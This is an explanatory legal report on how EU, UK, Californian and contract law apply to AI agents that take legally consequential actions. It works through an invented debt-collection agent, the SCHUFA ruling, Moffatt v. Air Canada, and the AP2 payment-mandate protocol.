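# Risk assessments and human review for AI agents that make automated decisions with legal effects

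## AI agents, automated decisions and impact assessments: the basics

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools, such as databases, email or payment services. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that process refunds, screen job applications and trigger invoice payments. Some acts by agents change a person's legal position, such as refusing credit, closing an account, reporting a debt or agreeing a contract. A *legally consequential action* is an agent's act that changes a person's legal position, affects them about as seriously, or legally binds the organisation or user the agent acts for.

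The EU, the UK and California all regulate decisions that software makes about people. Their rules differ in detail, but impact assessments and human review are common to them. An impact assessment is a written analysis of the harm that a planned use of personal data could do. In human review, a person with the power to change the outcome takes part in a decision or reconsiders it later. Both safeguards predate language-model agents, and it takes some work to apply them to software that may perform a dozen actions on a single case.

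### What an AI agent is

The EU AI Act does not define an agent, as Nannini and colleagues point out, so the working definitions come from regulators. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes an agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal, splitting a complex task into subtasks and running each with a suitable tool. In its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) similarly describes a language model connected to databases, memory and ways of acting on other systems. The ICO excludes chatbots without outside tools, even if vendors sell them as agents. It also states that its report is not guidance, so the description has no legal force.

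Four parts of an AI agent matter for this report. The *model* reads the instructions and the incoming material and works out the next step. *Tools* are the functions it can call, such as a database query or an email service. A language model on its own retains nothing from one case to the next, so designers add a separate *memory* to store the facts of the case and the steps so far. The system also keeps logs of what each component did. *Credentials* are the accounts and passwords that let the agent into other systems, either in a particular user's name or in the organisation's own.

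An agent's credentials limit what it can do to people. An agent that can only read a billing database can get a customer's balance wrong, but if it can also access the network controls, it can cut off the customer's service. The AEPD warns that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf by mistake or because of an attack.

A credit-scoring system takes in data about one applicant and returns a number, which a bank employee or a fixed rule then uses. An agent chooses the steps and also performs the act. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that producing a credit score can still be an automated decision in itself, as the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case. But reviewing an agent means examining a chain of steps, along which errors build up, rather than a single output. The AEPD gives the example of a badly written query that returns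 incomplete data, which the agent treats as complete and then acts on. Without tight controls, a small variation, such as a delayed reply from another system, can also change the agent's whole plan, so two customers with the same debt could receive different treatment.

### The arrears agent

In an invented example, a mobile-phone company runs an agent, the *arrears agent*, that handles 12,000 overdue accounts a month. In one month it does the following.

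| Act | Number | Share of overdue accounts | System it acts through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a payment reminder | 12,000 | 100% | Email |
| Agrees a payment plan | 3,000 | 25% | Billing system |
| Reports the customer to a credit bureau | 600 | 5% | The bureau's data interface |
| Suspends the line | 240 | 2% | Network controls |

The figures count acts, so one customer can appear in several rows, and the steps in a single case may fall in different months.

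Suppose a customer is two bills behind. A scheduled job starts the agent, which logs in to the billing database with its machine account and reads her name, contact details, balance and payment history. It finds no recent payment. The model drafts a plan to remind her, wait, offer instalments if she replies and escalate if she does not pay. The agent then writes and sends the reminder and records the date.

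She answers that her employer has cut her hours, and asks for more time to pay. No fixed menu of options would have covered her message, which is in ordinary prose. The model interprets it, checks the company's policy on instalments and offers three payments. She accepts, and the agent enters the plan in the billing system. When the date of the first instalment passes, the agent retrieves its note, queries the database again and finds no payment. It could send another reminder or make a new offer, among other options, but it reports her to the credit bureau. Two weeks later, with the balance still unpaid, it sends an order to the network controls that stops her phone from making calls.

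No employee of the company acted in this case. Suppose the customer had paid the instalment by a bank transfer that the database query did not cover. Each later step would follow reasonably from the false premise that the customer had not paid, and the error would now be in the credit bureau's records as well as the company's. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's report on agents, describes how information that a model has invented spreads in a similar way. The agent sends it on through its tools and databases, or to other agents, and it passes through the stages of a decision.

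### What the four laws regulate

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), regulates the processing of personal data. Processing covers almost any operation on information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to erasing it. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity. It applies to companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there and process their data in doing so. Article 22 deals with decisions that software makes alone.

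In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR govern significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with these articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A *significant decision* is one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. *Meaningful human involvement* means that someone who understands the case and has the authority to change the outcome takes part in the decision. An *automated decision* is any decision about a person made without such involvement. The regulator, the ICO, published its draft interpretation of the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation in March 2026.

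California's new regulations on how businesses handle consumers' personal information cover risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and *automated decisionmaking technology* (ADMT), according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). ADMT is the state's term for technology that processes personal information to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions, as California defines them, have until 1 January 2027 to meet the ADMT requirements.

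The EU AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they process personal data, and it imposes stricter duties where the risk is higher. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for those uses until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

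### Who answers for the agent

Under the GDPR, the *controller* is the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. A *processor* processes the data on the controller's behalf. An AI agent is neither a controller nor a processor. The ICO writes that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", and that organisations stay responsible for the processing even if they try to blame the agent for errors.

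Assigning these roles is harder when an agent calls many outside services. The AEPD suggests first imagining that an office assistant or an outside agency did the same job, settling the roles for that arrangement, and only then looking at what the agent adds. The phone company decides to collect its debts and chooses the means, so it is the controller. If it rents the language model from a supplier and sends customers' messages to it, the supplier is a processor. If the supplier also used those messages to train its own models, it would be pursuing its own purpose and would not fit the definition of a processor for that use. The credit bureau is probably a second controller, since it receives the reports for its own business. The AEPD takes that view of an insurer that receives treatment data from a clinic's agent.

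The AI Act uses different roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. Nannini and colleagues add that the company behind the underlying model may be a third party with separate duties. A phone company that built the arrears agent on a rented model would therefore be the controller, provider and deployer.

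### What an impact assessment is for

In an impact assessment, the controller examines possible harm to people while it can still change the design. The GDPR and the UK GDPR require a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) before processing that is likely to put people at high risk. California requires its own risk assessments. According to the AEPD, whether an agent needs a DPIA depends on the processing and the type of agent, and new technology alone does not trigger the requirement. A single agent might therefore need a DPIA for some of its jobs and not for others.

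The AEPD also separates effects that are certain from effects that are only possible, and it uses the word "risk" only for the possible ones. When the phone company lets its agent suspend 240 lines a month, it knows that those lines will stop working, and it has to ask whether that is proportionate to the debts. The risk is that some of the 240 customers had in fact paid. The company can estimate how many and reduce that number, for instance by widening the database query. An assessment that covered only mistakes would miss the harm that the agent does when it works as intended.

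### Three ways to involve a person

A company can give a person a say in what its agent does in three ways. Under *prior approval*, often called "human in the loop", a person must agree to an action before the agent takes it. Under *supervision*, or "human on the loop", the agent acts by default while a person watches and can step in. In *after-the-fact review*, a person reconsiders a decision that is already in effect, usually because the person affected has asked.

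People use the two loop phrases loosely, and Baum and Laux propose to define them by cause and effect. A person's role is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce a decision without that person. It is *corrective* if the process runs to its end by default and the person can stop or change it. The practical test is what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose the arrears agent puts suspensions in a queue each morning. If no suspension takes effect until a clerk approves it, the company has prior approval, and nobody is suspended on a day when the clerk is ill. If every suspension takes effect at five o'clock unless the clerk removes it, the company has supervision, and everyone on the list is suspended that day. The clerk's screen may look the same in both cases.

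Baum and Laux class periodic checks, such as a weekly audit of logs, as corrective, but observe that these checks change future decisions, not those already made. An audit on Friday may improve next week's suspensions, but it does nothing for the customer whose line was suspended on Tuesday. She needs someone to reopen her case, which UK law lets her ask for if the suspension counts as a significant automated decision. In the paper's terms, reopening the case is perhaps best understood as a new decision, with the reviewer as its gate.

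The labels apply to each act, so one agent can have several. Baum and Laux use the example of a car whose driver must confirm lane changes, can override the route, and has no time to intervene in emergency braking. Similarly, a clerk could approve an agent's suspensions, supervise its payment plans and never see the reminders it sends. The company can also set limits in advance. The ICO describes an agent that buys things freely up to a fixed sum and needs permission to spend more.

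Baum and Laux argue that well-run supervision may protect people better than an approval step where someone clicks "approve" without judging the case. Their argument is conceptual, and how real reviewers behave has to be tested by experiment.

### The order of the work

A company with an agent like this one has seven tasks, and the order matters because most of them depend on an earlier answer.

1. **Classify the action.** The company lists everything the agent can do and works out which acts are legally consequential. It does this act by act, since a reminder and a suspension will not come out the same.
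2. **Judge the human's part.** For each consequential act, it establishes whether anyone is meaningfully involved, looking at what the staff do in practice as well as at the procedure on paper.
3. **Check permission.** Where nobody is, it finds out whether the law allows the agent to decide alone, and on what conditions.
4. **Assess.** It works out which assessments are due and completes them before the agent goes live.
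5. **Place approvals.** The assessment shows which acts need a person's agreement first. A new approval step can change the answers to tasks 2 and 3, so the company has to go back over them.
6. **Test the reviewers.** People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as *automation bias*. The company needs to find out whether its clerks catch wrong suspensions when the queue contains some.
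7. **Handle challenges.** The customer who paid by bank transfer needs to reach a person who can restore her line and have the bureau's record corrected. Somebody also has to find the query that missed her payment, because it will have missed other people's.

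## Deciding whether an agent's action has legal or similarly significant effects on a person

The phone company's first task is to sort its agent's actions by how they affect customers. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that produces legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affects them. Article 22A of the UK GDPR sets nearly the same threshold. In *SCHUFA* (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Whether processing is solely automated depends on whether a human is meaningfully involved, which the company assesses as its second task. The rest of the test consists of four questions.

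1. Has the agent made a decision?
2. Is the decision about a person?
3. Does it have a legal effect on that person?
4. If not, does it affect the person about as seriously?

The ICO explains these terms at length in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), mainly in the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026. In *AI and recruitment*, apparently from August, the law firm Edwin Coe still advised employers not to wait for the final text. The ICO has kept the previous version online and will withdraw it once the update is final, so a company should check which is current before relying on either. The ICO (2026) also told ministers in May that it plans separate guidance on agentic AI, which may change some of the answers below.

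### What counts as a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, in its explanatory preamble, states that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU concluded that the concept is broad enough to cover many kinds of acts. The ICO describes a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does next or engage a person's rights.

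The ICO says a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information in some way, and a system that applies a simple rule chosen by a human may not be making one. In the ICO's example, a business chooses in advance which payment cards to take and its software accepts or rejects cards on that basis, so the business made the decision. A lettings platform does make a decision when it analyses a person's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour before allowing or blocking a lease.

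The ICO's reasoning in the payment-card example seems too generous when applied to debt collection. If the phone company adopted a rule suspending every line 60 days overdue, that reasoning would mean that the managers who wrote the rule made the decision and the software only carried it out, so none of the 240 suspensions would be an automated decision. Yet the same draft states that designing or building an automated system is not meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before any decision about a particular person. The ICO does not explain where setting a rule ends and designing a system begins. Its example also concerns a type of card, whereas a suspension depends on someone's payment record. The argument is riskier still in the EU because the CJEU reads "decision" broadly, although recital 71 does refer to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone.

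Most of what the arrears agent does counts as making decisions, because it interprets messages and picks among several next steps, which is more than applying a fixed rule. Sending a reminder is not a decision, because every overdue account gets one and the agent chooses little more than the wording. A database query that returns a balance is not a decision either, even when the balance is wrong.

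### Whether it is about a person

Article 22 protects identifiable people. If the agent suspends a sole trader's line, the sole trader has this protection as a person, but a limited company on the same tariff does not. Some of an agent's decisions, such as moving the nightly run of reminders from two o'clock to four, concern nobody in particular.

Decisions about groups need more care. An agent might conclude that customers who miss a first instalment rarely pay the second, and stop offering them new plans. This generalisation becomes a decision about an individual once the agent turns down a particular customer because of it. In another chapter of the draft, *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO warns that a pattern which holds for much of the population may not hold for an individual, and that the rules concern decisions about individuals.

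### Legal effect

A decision has a *legal effect* if it affects a person's legal status or rights. The ICO's examples are approving or refusing a public service, benefit or licence; working out how much tax someone owes; and enforcement, such as issuing a penalty, fine or charge. These include approvals, so a legal effect can be favourable.

Most of these examples involve public authorities, but rights under a contract are legal rights too. An agreed payment plan changes when a customer must pay, and a suspension withholds a service she has a contract for. If she really owes the money, the company can reasonably argue that the suspension leaves her rights unchanged, because its terms already allowed it to suspend for non-payment. That argument fails for the customer who had paid by bank transfer, and the company cannot know at the moment of suspension whether a customer really owes the money.

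The name of an action may not show its legal effect. If the billing system adds a late fee whenever the agent sends a second reminder, sending that reminder also increases the debt. The company should therefore classify each tool call by its effects in the systems it reaches.

### Similarly significant effect

An effect is *similarly significant* if it changes someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices about as much as a legal effect would. The European data protection regulators set out criteria in their 2017 guidelines on automated decisions, called WP251, which the AEPD restates for agents. The effect must be serious enough to deserve attention. More precisely, the decision must have the potential to do at least one of three things:

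- significantly affect the person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact;
- in the most extreme cases, exclude people or discriminate against them.

Since one is enough, a suspension that lasts two days can qualify even though it is neither prolonged nor permanent.

In doubtful cases, the ICO says the company should consider how far the decision affects the person's finances (including creditworthiness), employment, health, education, housing, access to essential public and private services, reputation, behaviour or choices. The draft's examples show how much depends on context. Freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can be a significant decision, while recommending a viewer's next film typically is not, even though the recommendation comes entirely from profiling. The ICO thinks the decision is probably significant when an online game profiles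 children as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing.

Each person's circumstances are hard to judge at scale. One of the 240 suspended customers may have a second phone, while another may depend on the line to reach a carer. The ICO says an organisation should apply the safeguards to all its decisions unless it is confident that it can identify who will be seriously affected. The phone company holds payment records but very little information about its customers' lives, so it should treat every suspension as significant.

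### When the decision comes before the visible act

An agent complicates the first question because the step that affects the customer may not be the step where the decision is made. For the customer who missed her instalment, the order to the network controls cut off her phone, but the decision had already been made by then.

The ICO advises organisations to consider the decision, its effect and the human's part together, because a company that identifies the wrong step as the decision will look for human involvement in the wrong place. For example, it might cite an engineer's confirmation of each network order as human involvement, even though the engineer sees only a line number and knows nothing about the debt.

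One workable method is to start from the effect and trace the agent's log back to the last step at which the outcome was still open. For this customer, that is probably the choice to escalate instead of sending another reminder or offering new terms. In other cases no single step will stand out, because a narrow query, a hasty reading of an email and a plan drafted weeks earlier may each contribute to the outcome. It then makes sense to treat the whole run as one decision, since otherwise a company could divide any decision into steps too small to count. The CJEU had a similar concern about a decision divided between two companies.

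### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that gives its business partners information about people's creditworthiness. It assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and uses that group's past behavior to calculate the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries that she said were wrong.

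SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it.

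On the first of its three conditions, the CJEU held that the concept of a decision was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that the scoring was profiling, and the question put to the court described it as automated. The condition about effects was harder to meet, because a score does not itself refuse anyone a loan. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. A score with that much influence affects the person significantly "at the very least", so the CJEU did not have to decide whether it also had a legal effect.

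The court then checked this reading against the purpose of Article 22. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal the only decision, SCHUFA would have made no automated decision and would not have to give OQ the explanation of the logic that the GDPR requires for such decisions. The bank could not give it either, because a bank generally does not have that information. To close this gap, the CJEU held that the score is itself the decision if it plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit.

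The ruling depends heavily on how lenders use credit scores. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it is less clear that a score can be a decision than that the other conditions of Article 22 hold, and the CJEU settled the matter by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of how third parties use scores. A score that lenders treat as one factor among several could therefore fall outside Article 22, even if a credit agency calculates it in the same way. The CJEU left open whether German law allows credit scoring by automated decision alone, and returned the case to Wiesbaden for a ruling on that question, according to the law firm Michalsons.

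### Rankings, flags and summaries

If an agent carries out every step itself, a company can identify the decision without *SCHUFA*, because the final act is automated and its effect is plain. The judgment matters when another business or a clerk in the same company acts on what the agent produces.

The CJEU's reasoning applies only partly to a clerk. The court described a gap that arises when one company calculates and another decides, "in which three stakeholders are involved". The phone company both runs the agent and employs the clerk, so it can explain both. But the court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on the number of companies, and neither does the test of how strongly someone draws on the output. A careful company would assume that the test also applies when its own clerk uses its own agent's output.

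A flag is the agent output most like a credit score. Suppose the arrears agent marks 240 accounts "suspend" and a clerk confirms 235 of them, or 98%. That looks like "almost all", though the CJEU named no percentage. The rate alone does not establish that she relied on the flags. If she opened each account, checked for payments and reached her own view, she may have agreed with the agent 235 times without relying on it. If she spent four seconds on each, the flag was the decision. The company therefore has to find out how she reviews the accounts.

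A ranking's effect on a person depends on whether there is a cut-off. Suppose the agent ranks 400 accounts by the likelihood that the customer will never pay, and the clerks have time to process 240 suspensions, starting from the top. The ranking then determines which customers lose their lines. If the clerks will instead get through all 400 files within the week and judge each one afresh, the ranking determines only the order of work.

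Summaries are the least certain case. The ICO considers that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely, in most cases, to have a legal or similarly significant effect. But a customer might write that her employer has cut her hours and she needs until the end of the month, and the agent might summarise this as "customer declines to pay". A clerk who sees only the summary will probably approve the suspension. The summary recommends nothing, but it contains a judgement about the customer, and the clerk relies on it completely. *SCHUFA* concerned a numerical prediction, and would have to be extended to cover a written summary. It may be better to treat this as a problem of human involvement, because the clerk did not have the facts.

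Reports to a credit bureau raise the same issue when several companies are involved, one step earlier than in *SCHUFA*. The phone company reports a debt, the bureau uses it to calculate a score, and a lender relies on the score. Whether the report is itself a decision with a significant effect would depend on how much weight the bureau and the lender give it. A reported debt may change nothing for someone with a long history of missed payments, but it could prevent someone with a clean record from getting a mortgage.

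German law, as the CJEU quotes it, restricts which unpaid debts may count towards a credit agency's score. A debt may count, for example, if the debtor has been sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, has been warned that a credit agency might take the debt into account, and has not objected. It may also count if the debtor has expressly acknowledged it. The customer in the example received only one reminder before the report, although her acceptance of an instalment plan might amount to an acknowledgement. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether the provision is compatible with Article 22. Even so, the provision shows that a legislature thought recording a debt was serious enough to require specific conditions.

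### Agents' other acts

The AEPD warns against assuming that everything an agent does falls under Article 22, and its guidelines distinguish automation from automated decisions. It gives the example of an agent that follows events on the internet and sends employees summaries suited to their declared interests. This involves personal data but no decision of the kind Article 22 covers. According to the AEPD, how much an agent may do unsupervised depends on how the organisation designs the processing and how it works in practice.

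Actions that fall outside Article 22 can still cause harm. An agent that can send emails or transfer files may disclose a customer's data to the wrong person without making any decision about her. Another indirect effect the AEPD describes is that a later user might extract details about earlier customers from a customer-service agent that keeps every case in one shared memory. The AEPD places such effects under the general duty to manage risks and recommends that organisations plan from the design stage for reversing certain actions.

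Reversibility is not part of the Article 22 test. The nearest criterion is a "prolonged or permanent" impact, and a reversible act can meet the test on other grounds. A phone company can restore a disconnected line in minutes, but that does not help a customer who missed a call about a job while it was off. An email containing a customer's bank details cannot be recalled, yet sending it may involve no automated decision. The company needs to record both whether each act is reversible and whether it meets the Article 22 test, because the two properties lead to different safeguards.

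### California's closed list

California leaves much less to judgement. Section 7001(ddd) of the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), defines a significant decision as one that "results in the provision or denial of" something in any of five categories.

| Category, in the regulation's words | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "financial or lending services" | Credit and loans, transmitting or exchanging funds, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing, "installment payment plans" |
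| "housing" | Any home, residence or sleeping place, permanent or temporary |
| "education enrollment or opportunities" | Admission, credentials such as degrees, suspension and expulsion |
| "employment or independent contracting opportunities or compensation" | Hiring, pay and benefits, allocation of work to employees, promotion, demotion, suspension, termination |
| "healthcare services" | Diagnosis, prevention and treatment of disease, and the assessment or care of someone's health |

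The definition excludes advertising to a consumer. It also excludes a housing decision that depends solely on whether the place is vacant or whether the consumer's payment has arrived.

Earlier drafts of the rules also covered insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods and services". In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the CPPA explains that it removed these to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement "at this time", and that it may return to the definition later. It also removed the words "access to". In *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (2025), Jordan Francis and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, say those words could have covered a navigation app that directs someone to a hospital. They read the final rules as applying only where a system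 directly determines whether a person gets the service.

California's definition and the GDPR both cover a refused loan, but they match much less closely elsewhere, although the CPPA describes its definition as consistent with the GDPR's approach. When an insurer sets a driver's premium from a risk score derived from social media posts, the ICO counts that as automated decision-making, but insurance is not on California's list. A case like *SCHUFA* would probably come out differently in California too, because a score that a bureau sends to a bank neither provides nor denies a loan. The bank would be the business making the significant decision. California's closed list is easier for companies to apply, since they can find most of their answers in its five categories. A European business has to estimate how badly an act will affect people it knows little about.

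### Classifying the arrears agent's acts

The next table applies all three tests to the arrears agent, assuming that the customers are individuals and that no person is meaningfully involved. It groups refused payment plans with agreed ones because each law can apply to either.

| Act | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a reminder | No, unless it adds a fee | No, unless it adds a fee | No |
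| Agrees or refuses a payment plan | Agreement: probably yes. Refusal: arguable | Agreement: probably yes. Refusal: probably yes | Probably yes |
| Reports the customer to a credit bureau | Arguable | Probably yes | Probably no |
| Suspends the line | Yes | Yes | No |

The jurisdictions differ most on suspending a customer's phone service. In the EU and the UK, suspension withholds a contracted service and cuts the customer off from one that many people need every day. The ICO's factors include essential private services without mentioning phones, but it would be odd to exclude them. Suspension has the same legal effect on the customer's contract in California, but the state's rules on automated decisions do not cover it because phone service is not in any of the five categories of significant decision. The CPPA deleted a category that might have included it.

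California's list includes payment plans, although they look like the mildest thing the agent does after reminders. The phrase "installment payment plans" may mean only a way to finance a purchase, since it appears next to loans and checking accounts. But nothing in the definition limits it to new purchases, and a company would be unwise to depend on the narrower meaning. Under European law, an agreed plan changes when the customer must pay, which suggests a legal effect. A refusal changes no existing right, so it counts only if its effect is similarly significant. It probably is if suspension follows soon after, and the ICO's checklist includes effects on a person's finances.

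The entry for credit reports is the most open to dispute. The UK answer is firmer because the ICO names creditworthiness as a factor, whereas the EU answer depends on how far back *SCHUFA* applies in the chain of steps leading to a credit decision. In both places, a company that reports every debt at a fixed age could also argue that it is applying a rule and not making a decision. That argument would be harder to make for the arrears agent, because it chose to report this customer when it could have offered her new terms. In California, the report does not itself provide or deny credit. The company would also need to check the California Consumer Privacy Act, the statute behind the regulations, for exemptions covering particular kinds of data. The CPPA chose not to repeat those exemptions in its definition.

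Under the state's rules, a Californian company with these monthly figures would therefore have to examine its 3,000 agreed plans but not its 240 suspensions. It would also have to examine its refusals to give customers more time. The other 9,000 overdue customers include people who were refused, people who paid after the first reminder, and people who never replied, so the company cannot count the refusals unless the agent logs each request and its answer.

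## Deciding whether an agent's action binds the organisation or the user

An agent's action can also have legal effects because it commits the company or person the agent acts for. When the arrears agent agrees a payment plan, the company may lose the right to demand the whole debt at once. An agent can also create commitments when it orders stock, pays an invoice, promises a refund or files a form with a public authority. The company needs to know which of these commitments it must honour, including any that no employee would have agreed to.

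### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Most American states have had a statute for years on whether an agent's action binds the organisation or the user. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the model text, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for example, follows the model almost word for word.

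Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form one if the person is free to refuse and has reason to know that her actions will complete the deal. An *electronic agent* is any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. This includes both an online bookshop's checkout page and the arrears agent.

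The drafters wanted to defeat the argument that there is no contract if no human intended one. In their commentary, they find the intention in how people program and use the machine. This suits a system that reorders parts when stock falls below a set level, but nobody programmed the arrears agent to offer this particular customer three instalments. The drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The company would probably have to honour the plan anyway, because the drafters treat an electronic agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results.

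UETA gives companies little help with mistakes. Section 10 lets an individual undo her own error, such as typing 1,000 for 100, if the other side's electronic agent gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly and return what she received without having benefited from it. If the company's agent makes the error, the ordinary law of mistake usually applies.

Some official documents still need a person. When a law requires a document to be sworn or notarised, UETA lets the responsible officer sign electronically but does not remove the need for the officer. In the drafters' example, the notary has to be in the room with the signer. An agent could prepare an affidavit for the phone company's court claim, but a person would still have to swear to it.

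### Whose act it is, and when it is unexpected

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the UN's trade law commission adopted in July 2024, is a template with no force until a state enacts it. Article 5, which resembles section 14 of UETA, prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it.

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed a procedure for deciding whose act it was, such as the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act belongs to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The commission's guide lists factors that may help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The phone company does all three, so the payment plans are its acts, even if it rents the language model from a supplier or the result is unexpected.

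Article 8, which states may leave out, gives the company a limited way to escape. The other party may not rely on an act if two things are true:

- the party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the act;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

Suppose a customer owes $90 and company policy allows three monthly instalments. If the agent offers her six, she has no reason to suspect an error, and the company would have to accept six. If the agent instead offers to settle the debt for $9, she should probably realise that the offer is a mistake.

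The first condition is harder to apply to a language model. A company that knows its agent sometimes invents terms arguably expects them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that a company cannot defend itself against a negligence claim by pointing out that its agent is unpredictable if the kind of harm was foreseeable. UNCITRAL's guide, however, focuses on the particular action and what a party could reasonably have expected in the circumstances. On that reading, the company could disown the $9 settlement despite knowing that its agent makes mistakes.

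Businesses can also settle these points in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this. The European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft. The terms are for contracts between businesses, so they would not cover the phone company's contracts with consumers.

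### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An agent can also cost a company money by giving a wrong answer. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already flown. Its answer linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about C$1,630 and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but would not pay the refund.

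In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada was liable despite the link, because customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought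 the total to C$812.02.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never put in evidence, so a company that produced its terms might do better. Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. A contract would entitle the customer to what the company promised, whereas misrepresentation compensates for a loss. If the arrears agent wrongly tells a customer that she has 14 days' grace before a credit report, she would have to show that she relied on this and lost money to claim for misrepresentation.

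Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt* alongside *Mobley v. Workday*. In *Mobley*, a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent, so suppliers of AI systems may also face claims. Blycha and colleagues regard it as an open question whether those who deploy agents should be liable even without fault.

### How a shopping agent pays

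Consumers face the same problem when they send an agent to shop for them. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let merchants and payment companies check what a user has authorised. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents' purchases need human authorisation and limits that others can verify.

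The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of an authorisation. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. Either kind can be *open*, setting limits for a future purchase, or *closed*, authorising one particular purchase.

If the user is present, she sees the final basket and price and approves the closed mandates herself. Otherwise, the purchase follows the steps below, which come mainly from AP2's *Flow Examples*. The figures are from AP2's sample data, in which a user wants one pair of gold trainers for at most $200.

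1. The user describes the task, and the agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows her the limits: these trainers, this merchant, no more than $200, within the next hour. She confirms her identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and the system signs the open mandates for her.
3. She leaves. The agent finds the trainers for $199, and the merchant signs the basket.
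4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own digital key. The open mandates specify that key, so another agent cannot use them.
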